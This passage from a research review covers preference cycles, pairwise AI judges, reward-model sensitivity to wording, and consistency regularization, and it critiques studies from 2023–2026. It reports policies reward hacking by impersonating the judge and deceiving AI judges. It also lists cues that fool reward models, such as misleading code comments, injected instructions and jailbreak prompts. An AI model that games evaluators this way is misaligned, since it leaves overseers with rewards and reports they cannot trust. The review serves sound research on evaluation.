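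Green had no advantage in the population, where each colour should win half its comparisons. But in a sample of this size, chance typically moves that share by about 1.4 percentage points, enough to make the fitted scores differ by roughly 0.06. With a KL weight of 0.1, that gap would lead the policy to favour one colour over another by less than two to one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained this way settles on a single answer only if the KL penalty is negligible.

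The cycle makes this outcome harmful because a rival colour can beat the chosen one more than half the time. But the cycle doesn't explain why the policy settled on one colour. If everyone had been indifferent between the colours, no rival could have won more than half the time, but the scores would still have been nearly tied and the policy could have chosen just as arbitrarily.

In another population of five, three members preferred blue to red. When the members compared only those two colours, both policies learned to answer blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues then added green. Two members ranked the colours red-green-blue and three ranked them blue-red-green, so nobody changed their mind about red and blue. The policy trained on the reward model switched to red almost every time, while the self-play policy kept answering blue.

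In these five rankings, as in the earlier example where two annotators disagree with three, red wins more comparisons overall even though most people prefer blue to red. When all pairs are sampled equally, red's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than blue's, but blue would score higher if more than half of the comparisons were between red and blue. Adding green reversed the order of red and blue, so the fault is context dependence rather than a cycle in the preferences.

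Ordinary judge error cannot explain either result, because the simulated people always voted according to their rankings and the reward model had at most three answers to score. But the experiment mostly confirms arithmetic, since anyone could have used the win rates to predict the switch to red and the nearly tied scores that the reward model learned from the cyclic population. It remains unknown how often real training data contains patterns this strong.

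### Answers that mean the same

Self-play did well with the colours, but it also depends on the judge. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). In each round, the policy writes five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a small pairwise judge, estimates how often each answer would win. Training then aims to change an answer's log probability in proportion to its win rate minus one half. An answer with a 95% win rate therefore gets the same target increase whether it beat very different answers or near-copies of itself.

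PairRM was overconfident when comparing near-copies. Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. PairRM often gave one answer a large advantage even when the similarity was above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers blame this for a decline in Llama 3 8B's results on two of three benchmarks, and report that their corrected method, S-SPPO, avoids it.

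| Llama 3 8B, round 1 → round 3 | SPPO | S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversations, scored out of 10) | 8.01 → 7.93 | 8.03 → 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult prompts, win rate) | 31.0% → 29.8% | 30.0% → 31.5% |
| AlpacaEval (win rate, adjusted for length) | 35.7% → 44.8% | 38.2% → 47.5% |

The correction has two parts. One moves the judge's estimate P towards one half when the winning and losing answers are similar:

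$$P_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - S)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here S is the similarity of the two answers. At a similarity of 0.9, a 95% win rate becomes 54.5%. The other part penalizes the policy if its internal representations of the two answers are too alike. This is meant to help the policy keep telling answers apart when most of its training signal has been weakened.

The evidence that overconfidence caused the decline is weak. Llama lost only 0.08 points on MT-Bench and 1.2 percentage points on Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, so a drop that small could easily be due to chance. Mistral 7B, the other model in the study, improved on both benchmarks from round to round under plain SPPO. All three benchmarks rely on AI judges, so none measures quality directly.

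Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the two parts of the correction separately, but only on AlpacaEval, where SPPO was already improving without the correction. By the third round, adjusting the win rates added 1.4 percentage points, penalizing similar representations added 0.4, and doing both added 2.7. The adjustment also weakens the training signal whenever the answers have anything in common, and a weaker signal might help by itself. A control that shrank every win rate towards one half by the same amount would have distinguished this effect from the effect of correcting for similarity.

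If overconfidence was to blame, the problem was at least partly incoherence, because a judge that strongly prefers an answer to its own paraphrase is reacting to wording that should not matter. But similar answers can differ in meaning. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem can be identical except for the last digit, and a judge should be confident about which is better. The correction would weaken that preference too. Since the similarity measure does not distinguish these cases, it is unclear how much of PairRM's confidence was a mistake.

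### Pairwise verdicts on mathematics

A side experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that pairwise verdicts can make reward hacking worse. In the main study, the researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They tested whether the judge is harder to fool when a critic argues against each solution. They checked the judge's verdicts against the problems' known answers, but kept those answers out of the judge's rewards.

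In the baseline, the judge read one solution at a time and voted on whether its final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In the side experiment, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the one it judged better earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The policy hacked this pairwise reward faster than a baseline that used the same total number of judgments, even though seeing a correct solution was meant to make the flaws in an incorrect one easier to spot.

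Kenton and colleagues describe this test as preliminary. They used the full set of problems, without holding any out for validation, and did not examine the resulting solutions in detail.

They think the judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness, which a perfectly consistent judge could also do. The pairwise format probably made this worse. If a policy solves 70% of problems and its two attempts are independent, 58% of pairs contain two correct or two incorrect solutions. The true share is probably higher, because two attempts at the same hard problem tend to fail together. The judge still has to pick a winner in these pairs, so the reward depends on something other than correctness. A judge that reads one solution at a time can reject both incorrect solutions.

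The main study also shows that hacking does not require cycles. The baseline judge scored each solution separately, yet the policy still learned to fool it. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting the length of its replies, hacking began sooner. One would expect both results from ordinary judge error.

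### Searching for disagreement

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained policies to look for an evaluator's mistakes instead of its approval. The evaluator was a set of five pairwise judges, each fitted to a different part of the data. A language model, in place of people, supplied the true preferences. Two policies played a game in which the leader wrote an answer and the follower read it and wrote an alternative. The follower received a higher reward when the five judges disagreed about the pair, and the leader received a higher reward when they agreed. The control was the same two policies before training.

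Disagreement among the judges is a reasonable sign of error. On new comparisons, their average verdict matched the true preference 92% of the time in the tenth of cases where they disagreed least, but only 59% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most. Training increased disagreement. Formenti and colleagues flagged any comparison with more disagreement than 90% of those from the untrained policies, and 34% of the trained policies' comparisons exceeded that threshold.

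The number of actual errors depends on which comparisons one counts:

| Share of comparisons | Trained policies | Untrained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the judges reversed the true preference | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| The judges reversed the true preference, flagged or not | 19.4% | 34.3% |

Training therefore more than doubled the errors that disagreement could reveal, but the judges made fewer errors overall. They may have made more errors before training because two answers from untrained copies of the same model are often close in quality, so a small misjudgment can reverse the preference.

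Even the doubling is less useful than it looks. About 30% of the trained policies' flagged comparisons were errors, while the figures for the untrained policies imply about 44%. A developer who paid people to check only flagged comparisons would find more errors per label with the untrained policies, but would need to generate about three times as many comparisons to get the same number of flags.

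The five judges could each have a consistent ranking and still disagree, because each could be wrong in its own way. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that any of them is incoherent, and this experiment concerns ordinary error. Formenti and colleagues also give a heuristic argument that pairwise judges are easier to hack than reward models, but this experiment does not test that claim.

### The missing control

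A limited search found no study that isolates the effect of cyclic preferences on trained policies. To do so, researchers would need to train the same policy with the same method against two equally accurate evaluators, one with cyclic preferences and one without, and compare the results against known correct answers.

Comparing a cyclic judge with a consistent judge of equal accuracy does not isolate the effect of the cycle. Suppose the true order of three responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, and a judge gets one of the three pairs wrong. Reversing A and B, or B and C, still gives a consistent ranking, while reversing A and C creates a cycle. All three judges are two-thirds accurate, but only the cyclic judge prefers the worst response to the best. A policy trained against it could therefore be worse because of the size of that mistake rather than because of the cycle.

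Four responses allow a fairer comparison. Suppose their true values are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a judge makes two errors, one between neighbours in the true order and one between responses two places apart. Of the six possible judges, four have consistent rankings and two have cycles. The table shows the average value of the trained policy's answers, assuming the policy divides its answers equally between responses that tie for first place.

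| What training aims for | Consistent judges | Cyclic judges |
|---|---|---|
| The highest win rate against an equal mix of the four responses | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| A von Neumann winner | 2.25 | 1.83 |

With the equal mix of opponents, the cyclic judges lead to slightly better policies because they always rank the two best responses as tied for first, while a consistent judge sometimes ranks the second- or third-best response alone at the top. With the von Neumann winner, the cyclic judges lead to worse policies, because the only mixture of responses that no challenger can beat gives one of the two worst responses a third of the time. Cycles could therefore help or harm at the same accuracy, depending on the training method.

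Researchers would also have to match how strongly the two evaluators separate good responses from bad ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a perfectly accurate reward model did worse than less accurate ones when its scores for different responses were too close together. Cycles also bring win totals closer together. A consistent judge of four responses gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, while the cyclic judges above give 2, 2, 1 and 1. By Kendall and Smith's formula, each additional cyclic triple lowers the variance of the win totals if every comparison has a winner. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, the policy might learn less from a cyclic judge just because its rewards were closer together.

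A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set also doesn't fully predict how it will perform in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that policies trained against reasoning judges could earn high scores by deceiving AI judges, including ones they had not trained against.

### The closest experiments

A comparison in *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing control. An AI judge compared every pair of responses in a group from the policy, Qwen3 14B, and each response's reward depended on how many comparisons it won. In another version, the researchers broke any cycles by deleting verdicts at random before calculating the rewards. If one of the three verdicts in a cycle is wrong, deleting one at random removes the cycle but leaves the expected error rate at one in three.

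Policies averaged 51.6% on Arena-Hard over five training runs, with or without random removal of preference cycles from the training data. Policies trained after deleting only the verdicts that conflict with an estimated overall ranking averaged 52.9%. If that gain is real, it probably comes from removing errors, since removing cycles at random had no effect.

The test could have missed a modest effect, because the variation between runs was large enough to hide a true difference of about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. The same judge also produced cycles in only 6.7% of groups of four responses on a standard benchmark, so removing them may have changed few of the rewards. The result still suggests that cycles at this rate do limited damage.

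Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with four different prompts for the judge. The prompt with the fewest cycles, at 2.3%, had the lowest accuracy, at 77%, but led to the best result for ordinary win-rate rewards, 51.6%. The prompt with the most cycles had the highest accuracy, 86%, and led to a result of 50.6%. These differences are too small to show that cycles matter more than accuracy. The prompt that scored 50.6% here scored 51.6% in the comparison with random deletion, in what appears to be the same set-up. The low cycle rate also arises because a cautious prompt leads the judge to declare more ties, and a tied pair cannot be part of a cycle.

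In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of cycles with the same judge model. They gave the judge a checklist for each prompt and asked for either one overall verdict or a separate verdict on each item. The separate verdicts contained fewer cycles. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on them scored 49.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 44.2% for one trained on overall verdicts, but the two scored almost the same on AlpacaEval (55.4% and 55.3%). The policy trained on separate verdicts was also trained for a different objective, doing well on whichever item it was worst at. Its advantage on Arena-Hard could come from that objective, or from more accurate verdicts, as easily as from fewer cycles.

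*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compares policies trained against evaluators that can represent cycles with policies trained against evaluators that cannot. The evaluators' accuracy is not matched here either, because the proposed evaluator, which can represent cycles, is also more accurate on a standard test of reward models. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has a more promising design. Before using several judging methods to train policies, it measures their accuracy, their stability, and how often they give two responses the same reward. If it also counted cycles, and some of the methods had similar accuracy, it would come close to providing the missing control.

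It is easier to find evidence that ordinary error is enough to produce hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small policies against fixed AI judges in 12 combinations. It measured each judge by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Hacking was less severe against judges with a higher AUC, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The judges scored each answer separately, so preference cycles cannot explain this pattern. However, the study covers only one task, with policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters and no KL penalty.

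## Reward scores that change with wording, and consistency regularization

A reward model's scores cannot form a cycle at a fixed prompt, but they can change with wording, and a policy can exploit this. Researchers have tested reward models by altering texts in controlled ways. They have also tried to fix the problem with consistency regularization, which adds a training penalty when a reward model scores equivalent texts differently. The penalty makes scores steadier but not always more accurate.

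### Telling similar questions apart

In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired questions that look alike but need different answers, rather than rewording a question and checking that the scores stayed the same. In one pair, the first question asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, takes such pairs from datasets for question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing.

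Given one question from a pair, reward models built on LLaMA 7B scored its correct answer above the other question's answer 53.6% of the time. Given an answer, they scored it higher with its own question than with the other question 49.4% of the time. Guessing would get 50% on both tests. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, got 82.8% and 81.7%, respectively.

A reward model that ignored the question would also get 50% on the first test, since it would prefer the same answer both times and be right once. The result therefore suggests that these models largely ignored the question when judging answers. The second test is harder to interpret because Bradley–Terry training compares responses to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts have no common scale, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out. If a reward model added a large bonus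 to every answer to one question, it would be right about one answer in each pair and wrong about the other, so it would get 50% even if it ranked the answers to each question perfectly.

Shen and colleagues proposed two fixes that need little extra computation. ConvexDA makes five variants of each training example by swapping words in the responses for synonyms. It maps the variants to points on a plane according to their meaning, then replaces the original with a variant at a corner of the shape enclosing the points, so the dataset doesn't grow. After training, RewardFusion averages a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together, the fixes raised the two results to only 57.3% and 54.1%.

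Fine-tuning a reward model on examples in the benchmark's format worked better, with results of 64.2% and 62.9%. Shen and colleagues then trained one policy on a reward model fine-tuned this way and another on a standard one. The policy trained on the fine-tuned model scored 3.89 out of 10 on MT-Bench's single-turn questions, compared with 3.44 for the other. Human raters also found its answers more useful, though no more relevant and hardly more factual. Yet fine-tuning had raised the reward model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons only from 75.6% to 76.6%.

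Ordinary accuracy therefore seems to miss something that matters in training. But the experiment had no control in which a reward model received the same amount of extra training on ordinary examples, and no policy was trained with ConvexDA or RewardFusion. Also, the fine-tuning taught sensitivity to meaning, which is different from insensitivity to wording.

### Rewording the answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models are indifferent to wording. It alters the texts in RewardBench, a standard test with a better and a worse response to each prompt, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations follow a template, such as adding a random web address, or placing the better response above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Others imitate everyday variation, including paraphrases, typos, and letters replaced by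 lookalikes from other alphabets. The rest target particular subjects, for example by renaming variables in code or adding a jailbreak prompt designed to get harmful answers.

They tested ten leading evaluators, seven of which score one response at a time. The table shows how often three of those seven scored the better response higher before and after some of the changes.

| Change | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | URM 8B |
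|---|---|---|---|
| Random web address added | 92% → 89% | 89% → 88% | 88% → 91% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 85% → 84% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 85% → 73% |
| Lookalike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 84% → 60% |
| Better response shown above the prompt | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 87% → 44% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 98% → 91% |
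| "Bad" and "good" comments added (code) | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 86% → 15% |

When accuracy falls to nearly 50%, as it does with lookalike letters, the reward model can barely distinguish the two responses. Accuracy far below 50% means that it is following a misleading cue. In the last row, every line of the correct program has the comment "bad" and every line of the faulty program has the comment "good". Skywork preferred the faulty program 78% of the time. When both programs had the comment "bad", its accuracy stayed at 93%, so the reversal came from the difference between the comments, not from adding comments.

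Misleading cues are the greater danger in training, because a policy can add them to its own answers. Most of the 28 changes alter both responses in the same way, so a bonus for a certain style would cancel out and leave the ranking unchanged. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that scores often moved a lot even when accuracy did not.

A fall in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency, because a verdict that changes from wrong to right is inconsistent but raises accuracy. Adding meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" raised the accuracy of another reward model, QRM 8B, from 71% to 83%. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a more sensitive measure in *Reward Auditor*. For each pair of responses, they calculate how far a change lowers the reward model's probability that the better response wins, then divide the average fall by its standard deviation. This measure detects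 a fall from 90% to 60%, even though the same response still wins. But rises and falls still cancel in the average, so a very erratic reward model could pass.

### The consistency penalty

To steady a reward model, Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each response in HelpSteer2, the dataset of human ratings mentioned earlier. They then trained the reward model to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

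Here x is the prompt, y the original response, ỹ its paraphrase and s the human rating. The first term penalizes differences between the reward model's score and the human rating. The second is the consistency penalty, which grows with the square of the difference between the scores for y and ỹ. Its weight, α, is usually 10. This reward model learns from ratings rather than Bradley–Terry comparisons, so its scores have a fixed scale.

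For comparison, they also trained a reward model with plain data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another response with the same rating:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \big(r(x,\tilde y) - s\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose people rate a response 3, and a reward model scores it 3.2 but scores two paraphrases of it 2.2 and 3.6. The paraphrases' scores differ from the original's by 1.0 and 0.4. The consistency penalty is ten times the square of each gap, which gives 10 and 1.6. Adding the original's squared error of 0.04 to each penalty and averaging the two sums gives a loss of 5.84. The table compares this with a reward model that scores all three versions 2.

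| Scores for the original and two paraphrases | Loss with consistency penalty | Loss with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 2.2, 3.6 | 5.84 | 0.54 |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The second reward model has the lower loss under the consistency penalty, although it scores every version a full point too low, while the first has the lower loss under augmentation. A perfect reward model would score 3 every time and have no loss under either method. When a model can't achieve that, a weight of 10 makes agreement between scores matter much more than accuracy.

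The results show this trade-off. Each cell gives accuracy on the original test, then on the altered texts.

| Subject | Standard | Augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

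Wu and colleagues emphasize that the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy between original and altered texts on difficult chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7. However, more than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original texts. On safety, the penalty made the reward model less accurate on both the original and the altered texts. In the other three subjects, accuracy on the altered texts rose by three to four points, which is a real gain, but smaller than the reduction in the drop.

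Wu and colleagues reply that the original test overstates the accuracy of reward models that have learned its quirks. In its mathematics questions, every correct solution has its final answer in a box and every incorrect one has it under a heading, so a reward model can identify the correct solution by format alone. Losing accuracy gained this way would not matter. But they do not show that such quirks explain the lower accuracy on chat and safety.

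The penalty also helped with changes it was never trained on. For chat, the average drop from changes other than paraphrasing shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3. Oddly, the drop from paraphrasing, which the penalty targets, barely changed on difficult chat (6.6 to 6.4 points) and grew slightly on reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). Reduced sensitivity to paraphrasing therefore cannot fully explain the improvement.

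### Policies trained on steadier scores

To test the effect on policies, Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They also fine-tuned the language model on answers selected this way. In both cases, a judge preferred the answers obtained using the reward model trained with the consistency penalty to those obtained using the standard reward model, in up to 59% of comparisons.

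The judge was Llama 3 70B, which also wrote the paraphrases for training, so the regularized reward model may have learned some of that model's preferences. Among answers of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for selection but only 52% for the fine-tuned policy. With at most 250 comparisons, 52% can't be distinguished from an even split. Wu and colleagues also compared only against the standard reward model, so part of the benefit might come from the additional paraphrased data rather than the regularization.

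Selecting the best of 64 answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than a long run of reinforcement learning, where the consistency penalty could reduce reward hacking without improving the reward model. Suppose a reward model cannot separate quality from a random effect of wording that has a tenth of quality's variance. Ordinary training on ratings would multiply this mixed signal by 0.91, while training with the consistency penalty at α = 10 would multiply it by 0.32. The penalty would shrink all gaps between scores by the same factor, including those between paraphrases, and leave every ranking unchanged. In reinforcement learning, this would act like a KL weight 2.8 times as large, so the policy would drift less and might hack less.

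This would not affect Wu and colleagues' selection experiments, since choosing the top answer depends only on the ranking. Reinforcement learning experiments can rule it out by putting scores on a common scale. To compare ordinary reward models with ones trained to withstand attacks, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) rescales each model's scores using their mean and standard deviation on the starting policy's answers.

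### Teaching what should change the score

A reward model can more easily be both steady and accurate if its training also includes changes to answers that should change their scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Crome that includes such changes. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

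Crome also uses pairs that should tie. It takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question, to which neither is relevant. For each such pair, training adds the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that ignores the question, as those in Contrast Instructions seemed to, cannot satisfy both this loss and the original preference.

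With Gemma 2 9B as the base, Crome's single-score reward model reached 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training and 83.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. But it scored 3.3 points below RRM on difficult chat. Among evaluators that compare two answers at once, with a smaller model writing the artificial pairs, Crome led RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench. Most of its advantage over RRM therefore came from higher accuracy in general rather than from steadier scores when the wording changes.

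Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases as the tied pairs. This worked better than using no ties but was not the best choice on either benchmark. They warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's real quality.

*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies consistency regularization within a single response. It defines the reward of an unfinished response as the average reward of its possible continuations, weighted by how likely a language model is to write each one. If the next word has a probability of 90%, and rewards range from 0 to 1, adding that word can change the reward by at most 0.1. The training loss therefore encourages similar rewards before and after a predictable word, and allows larger changes at surprising ones.

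With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0% to 75.8%. Penalizing only the difference between neighbouring rewards gave 73.3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that making neighbouring rewards similar achieves little if the rewards are arbitrary, so their loss also trains the reward for each part of a response to predict whether people preferred the whole response. On about 500 prompts, a policy trained with the new reward model won 50.6% of comparisons and lost 47.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

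Another approach corrects the reward model while it is in use, without changing its training. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. It finds features that are unusually active when altered text reverses a preference, then suppresses them. The method reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and false claims. Because it finds these features by comparing original text with known alterations, it may miss kinds of cues that nobody has thought to test.

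### Rewording the goal

Reward models for robots also give scores that change with the wording of the prompt. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate robots' progress towards a goal from 1 to 5 in 2,390 recordings. They described each goal in several equivalent ways. For example, they reworded "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to begin with "After picking radish". They counted a contradiction when the same recording scored 1 or 2 with one wording and 4 or 5 with another.

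When the rewording switched between describing an action and describing its result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory answers on 61% of recordings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16%. Two smaller models trained specifically to rate robots had the lowest contradiction rates, 9% and 11%. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to be less consistent.

When only synonyms changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent than Gemini 3 Flash but less accurate. It gave inconsistent scores on 5% of recordings, compared with 27% for Gemini, but its average score was typically off by a full point, compared with 0.68 points for Gemini.

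Even so, the more consistent models usually chose better recordings. Across 11 models that each tried to pick the best of 20 recordings, the contradiction rate correlated at 0.88 with the gap in quality between the chosen recording and the best one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best despite its large scoring error, because a model that scores every recording a point too low can still rank them correctly. Jeung and colleagues conclude that contradictions lead to worse choices. But the models with more contradictions were also worse at ranking pairs of recordings, so poor understanding of the videos could have caused both the contradictions and the worse choices.

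They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across wordings. For two wordings, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap, so this is the same penalty as Wu and colleagues' with a different weight. Contradictions fell from 20% to 6% on the hardest rewordings, and the average error fell from 1.02 to 0.37. But the starting model had not been specifically trained to rate robots, so much of the gain may come from the human ratings used in training. A dedicated model of the same size, trained on such ratings without the penalty, had a contradiction rate of 9% on the hardest rewordings and an average error of 0.46. On synonyms, it contradicted itself slightly less often than the model with the penalty.

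Comparing scores across wordings of a prompt makes sense here because the ratings have a fixed meaning. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, however, rewording a prompt can raise every response's score by the same amount without changing any preference. A consistency penalty on the raw scores would penalize this harmless shift. Comparing the gap between two responses' scores under each wording would avoid this.

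### Consistent but wrong

A reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly consistent but useless. The rating term in Wu and colleagues' loss prevents this extreme, but the safety results show that a reward model can become more consistent but less accurate. Any report of improved consistency should therefore include accuracy, preferably on the altered texts as well as the originals.

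The penalty also assumes that a paraphrase is as good as the original. Human reviewers judged that 25 of the 210 paraphrases written for the robot benchmark (12%) had changed the meaning. An automatic filter caught 24 of the 25, but Wu and colleagues relied on small manual checks. If a response deserves a 3 and its clumsy paraphrase a 2, the loss Wu and colleagues use is lowest when both score 3, because only the original has a rating. This trains the reward model to score clumsy wording as highly as good wording. That would be a serious fault in scoring poems, because much of a poem's quality lies in its choice of words.

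Consistency regularization doesn't penalize a bias that affects all the paraphrases equally. If a reward model adds a point for length, and the paraphrases are about as long as the original, the point cancels out when their scores are compared. Wu and colleagues' method is particularly weak against style bias because they asked for paraphrases that kept the original style. In the earlier example of a correct and a wrong answer in three styles, their penalty would compare one confident version with another but never with a plain one, so the wrong answer could keep its winning score of 2.3.

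Paraphrasing across styles would help in that example. If every version of an answer received the average score of all its versions, the correct answer would win by 1.73 to 1.57. But a false claim that the reward model scores as if it were true would get the same inflated score in every style, and no consistency penalty would detect the error.

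## Removing cycles before training

A consistency penalty makes a reward model's scores less sensitive to changes in wording, but a pairwise judge can still produce cycles. The most direct fix is to treat each cycle as a mistake and remove it. Developers can remove cycles from the rewards while a policy trains, or from the verdicts used to train a judge.

### Deleting verdicts

*Voting with the Graph*, which first appeared in October 2025 as *Taming the Judge*, removes cycles from an AI judge's preferences before computing rewards. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, with no arrow for a tie. The method then tries to delete as few arrows as possible until no cycles remain. The reward for a response is its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts.

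Finding the smallest set of verdicts to delete is very slow for large groups of responses, so the method uses a shortcut from 1993 that builds a ranking. A response that none of the others beats takes the highest open place in the ranking, and one that beats none of the others takes the lowest. If there is neither, the response with the most wins minus losses takes the highest open place. The process repeats with the remaining responses, and the method then deletes every verdict that contradicts the finished ranking.

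Suppose the true order of four responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. The judge gets five of the six pairs right but prefers D to A. Deleting that verdict breaks every cycle, and no other single deletion does.

| Response | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | After deleting D over A | If the shortcut ranks B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 |
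| D | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The last column shows how the shortcut can go wrong. A and B both start with two wins and one loss, so the rule doesn't favour A. If B goes first and A second, the method deletes the correct verdict that A beats B along with the incorrect one, and B gets the highest reward. With only four responses, a program could avoid this by checking all 24 possible rankings.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also propose a measure, the cycle incidence rate, which is the percentage of groups that contain at least one cycle. In groups of four, it ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that flipped coins would have a rate of 62.5%. The rate rises with group size. If there are no ties, a group of four that contains a cycle has one or two cyclic triples out of four. A rate of 6.7% therefore means that 1.7% to 3.4% of triples are cyclic, which is similar to the rate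 for the judges of summaries described earlier.

### Averaging wins instead

A simpler option is to keep every verdict and reward each response for its share of wins against other responses to the same prompt. The training systems ArenaRL and Reasoning Arena are built on tournaments of this kind.

The two approaches differ most on a three-way cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under averaging, each response has one win and one loss, so all three tie and the policy learns nothing from the group. Deleting the verdict that C beats A gives A a reward of 1, B zero and C −1. Deleting either of the other verdicts would also break the cycle, but would put B or C first.

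The invented winner also counts as much in training as a real one. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in one of the main experiments, rescales the rewards in each group to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Three consistent verdicts would give A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, while the broken cycle gives them 1, 0 and −1. The two sets of rewards become the same after rescaling, so the policy gets the same training signal from a broken cycle as from a clear ranking.

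This doesn't necessarily bias the policy. If the same kinds of response appear in many groups and the method breaks ties at random, each kind will come first about equally often. The effects of these arbitrary wins then cancel out on average, and they only make training noisier.

Tournaments that leave out comparisons can also produce false winners. A knockout needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but when three responses form a cycle, the one that sits out the first round always wins. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and C sits out the first round, then A beats B and loses to C.

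Neither averaging nor deletion stops a policy from moving around a cycle. Suppose C beats A, A beats B and B beats C, and a group of eight contains four responses like A, two like B and two like C, with similar responses tying. With averaging, wins minus losses come to 2 for each C-like response, 0 for each A-like response and −2 for each B-like response. The smallest deletion that breaks the cycle removes the four verdicts in which B beats C, which changes these totals to 4, 0 and −4. After rescaling, the rewards from the two methods are identical. Both push the policy towards C because C beats its most common response, and once C is common, the same calculation favours B.

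### Training results

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained two policies on 1,000 real user queries, with Qwen3 32B as the judge, and repeated each run five times. The table compares averaging with deletion.

| Averaging → deletion | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 51.6% → 52.9% | 51.9% → 52.5% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 7.58 → 8.06 | 6.89 → 7.46 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.10 → 7.54 | 6.66 → 6.79 |
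| WritingBench (writing tasks) | 8.44 → 8.56 | 8.39 → 8.37 |

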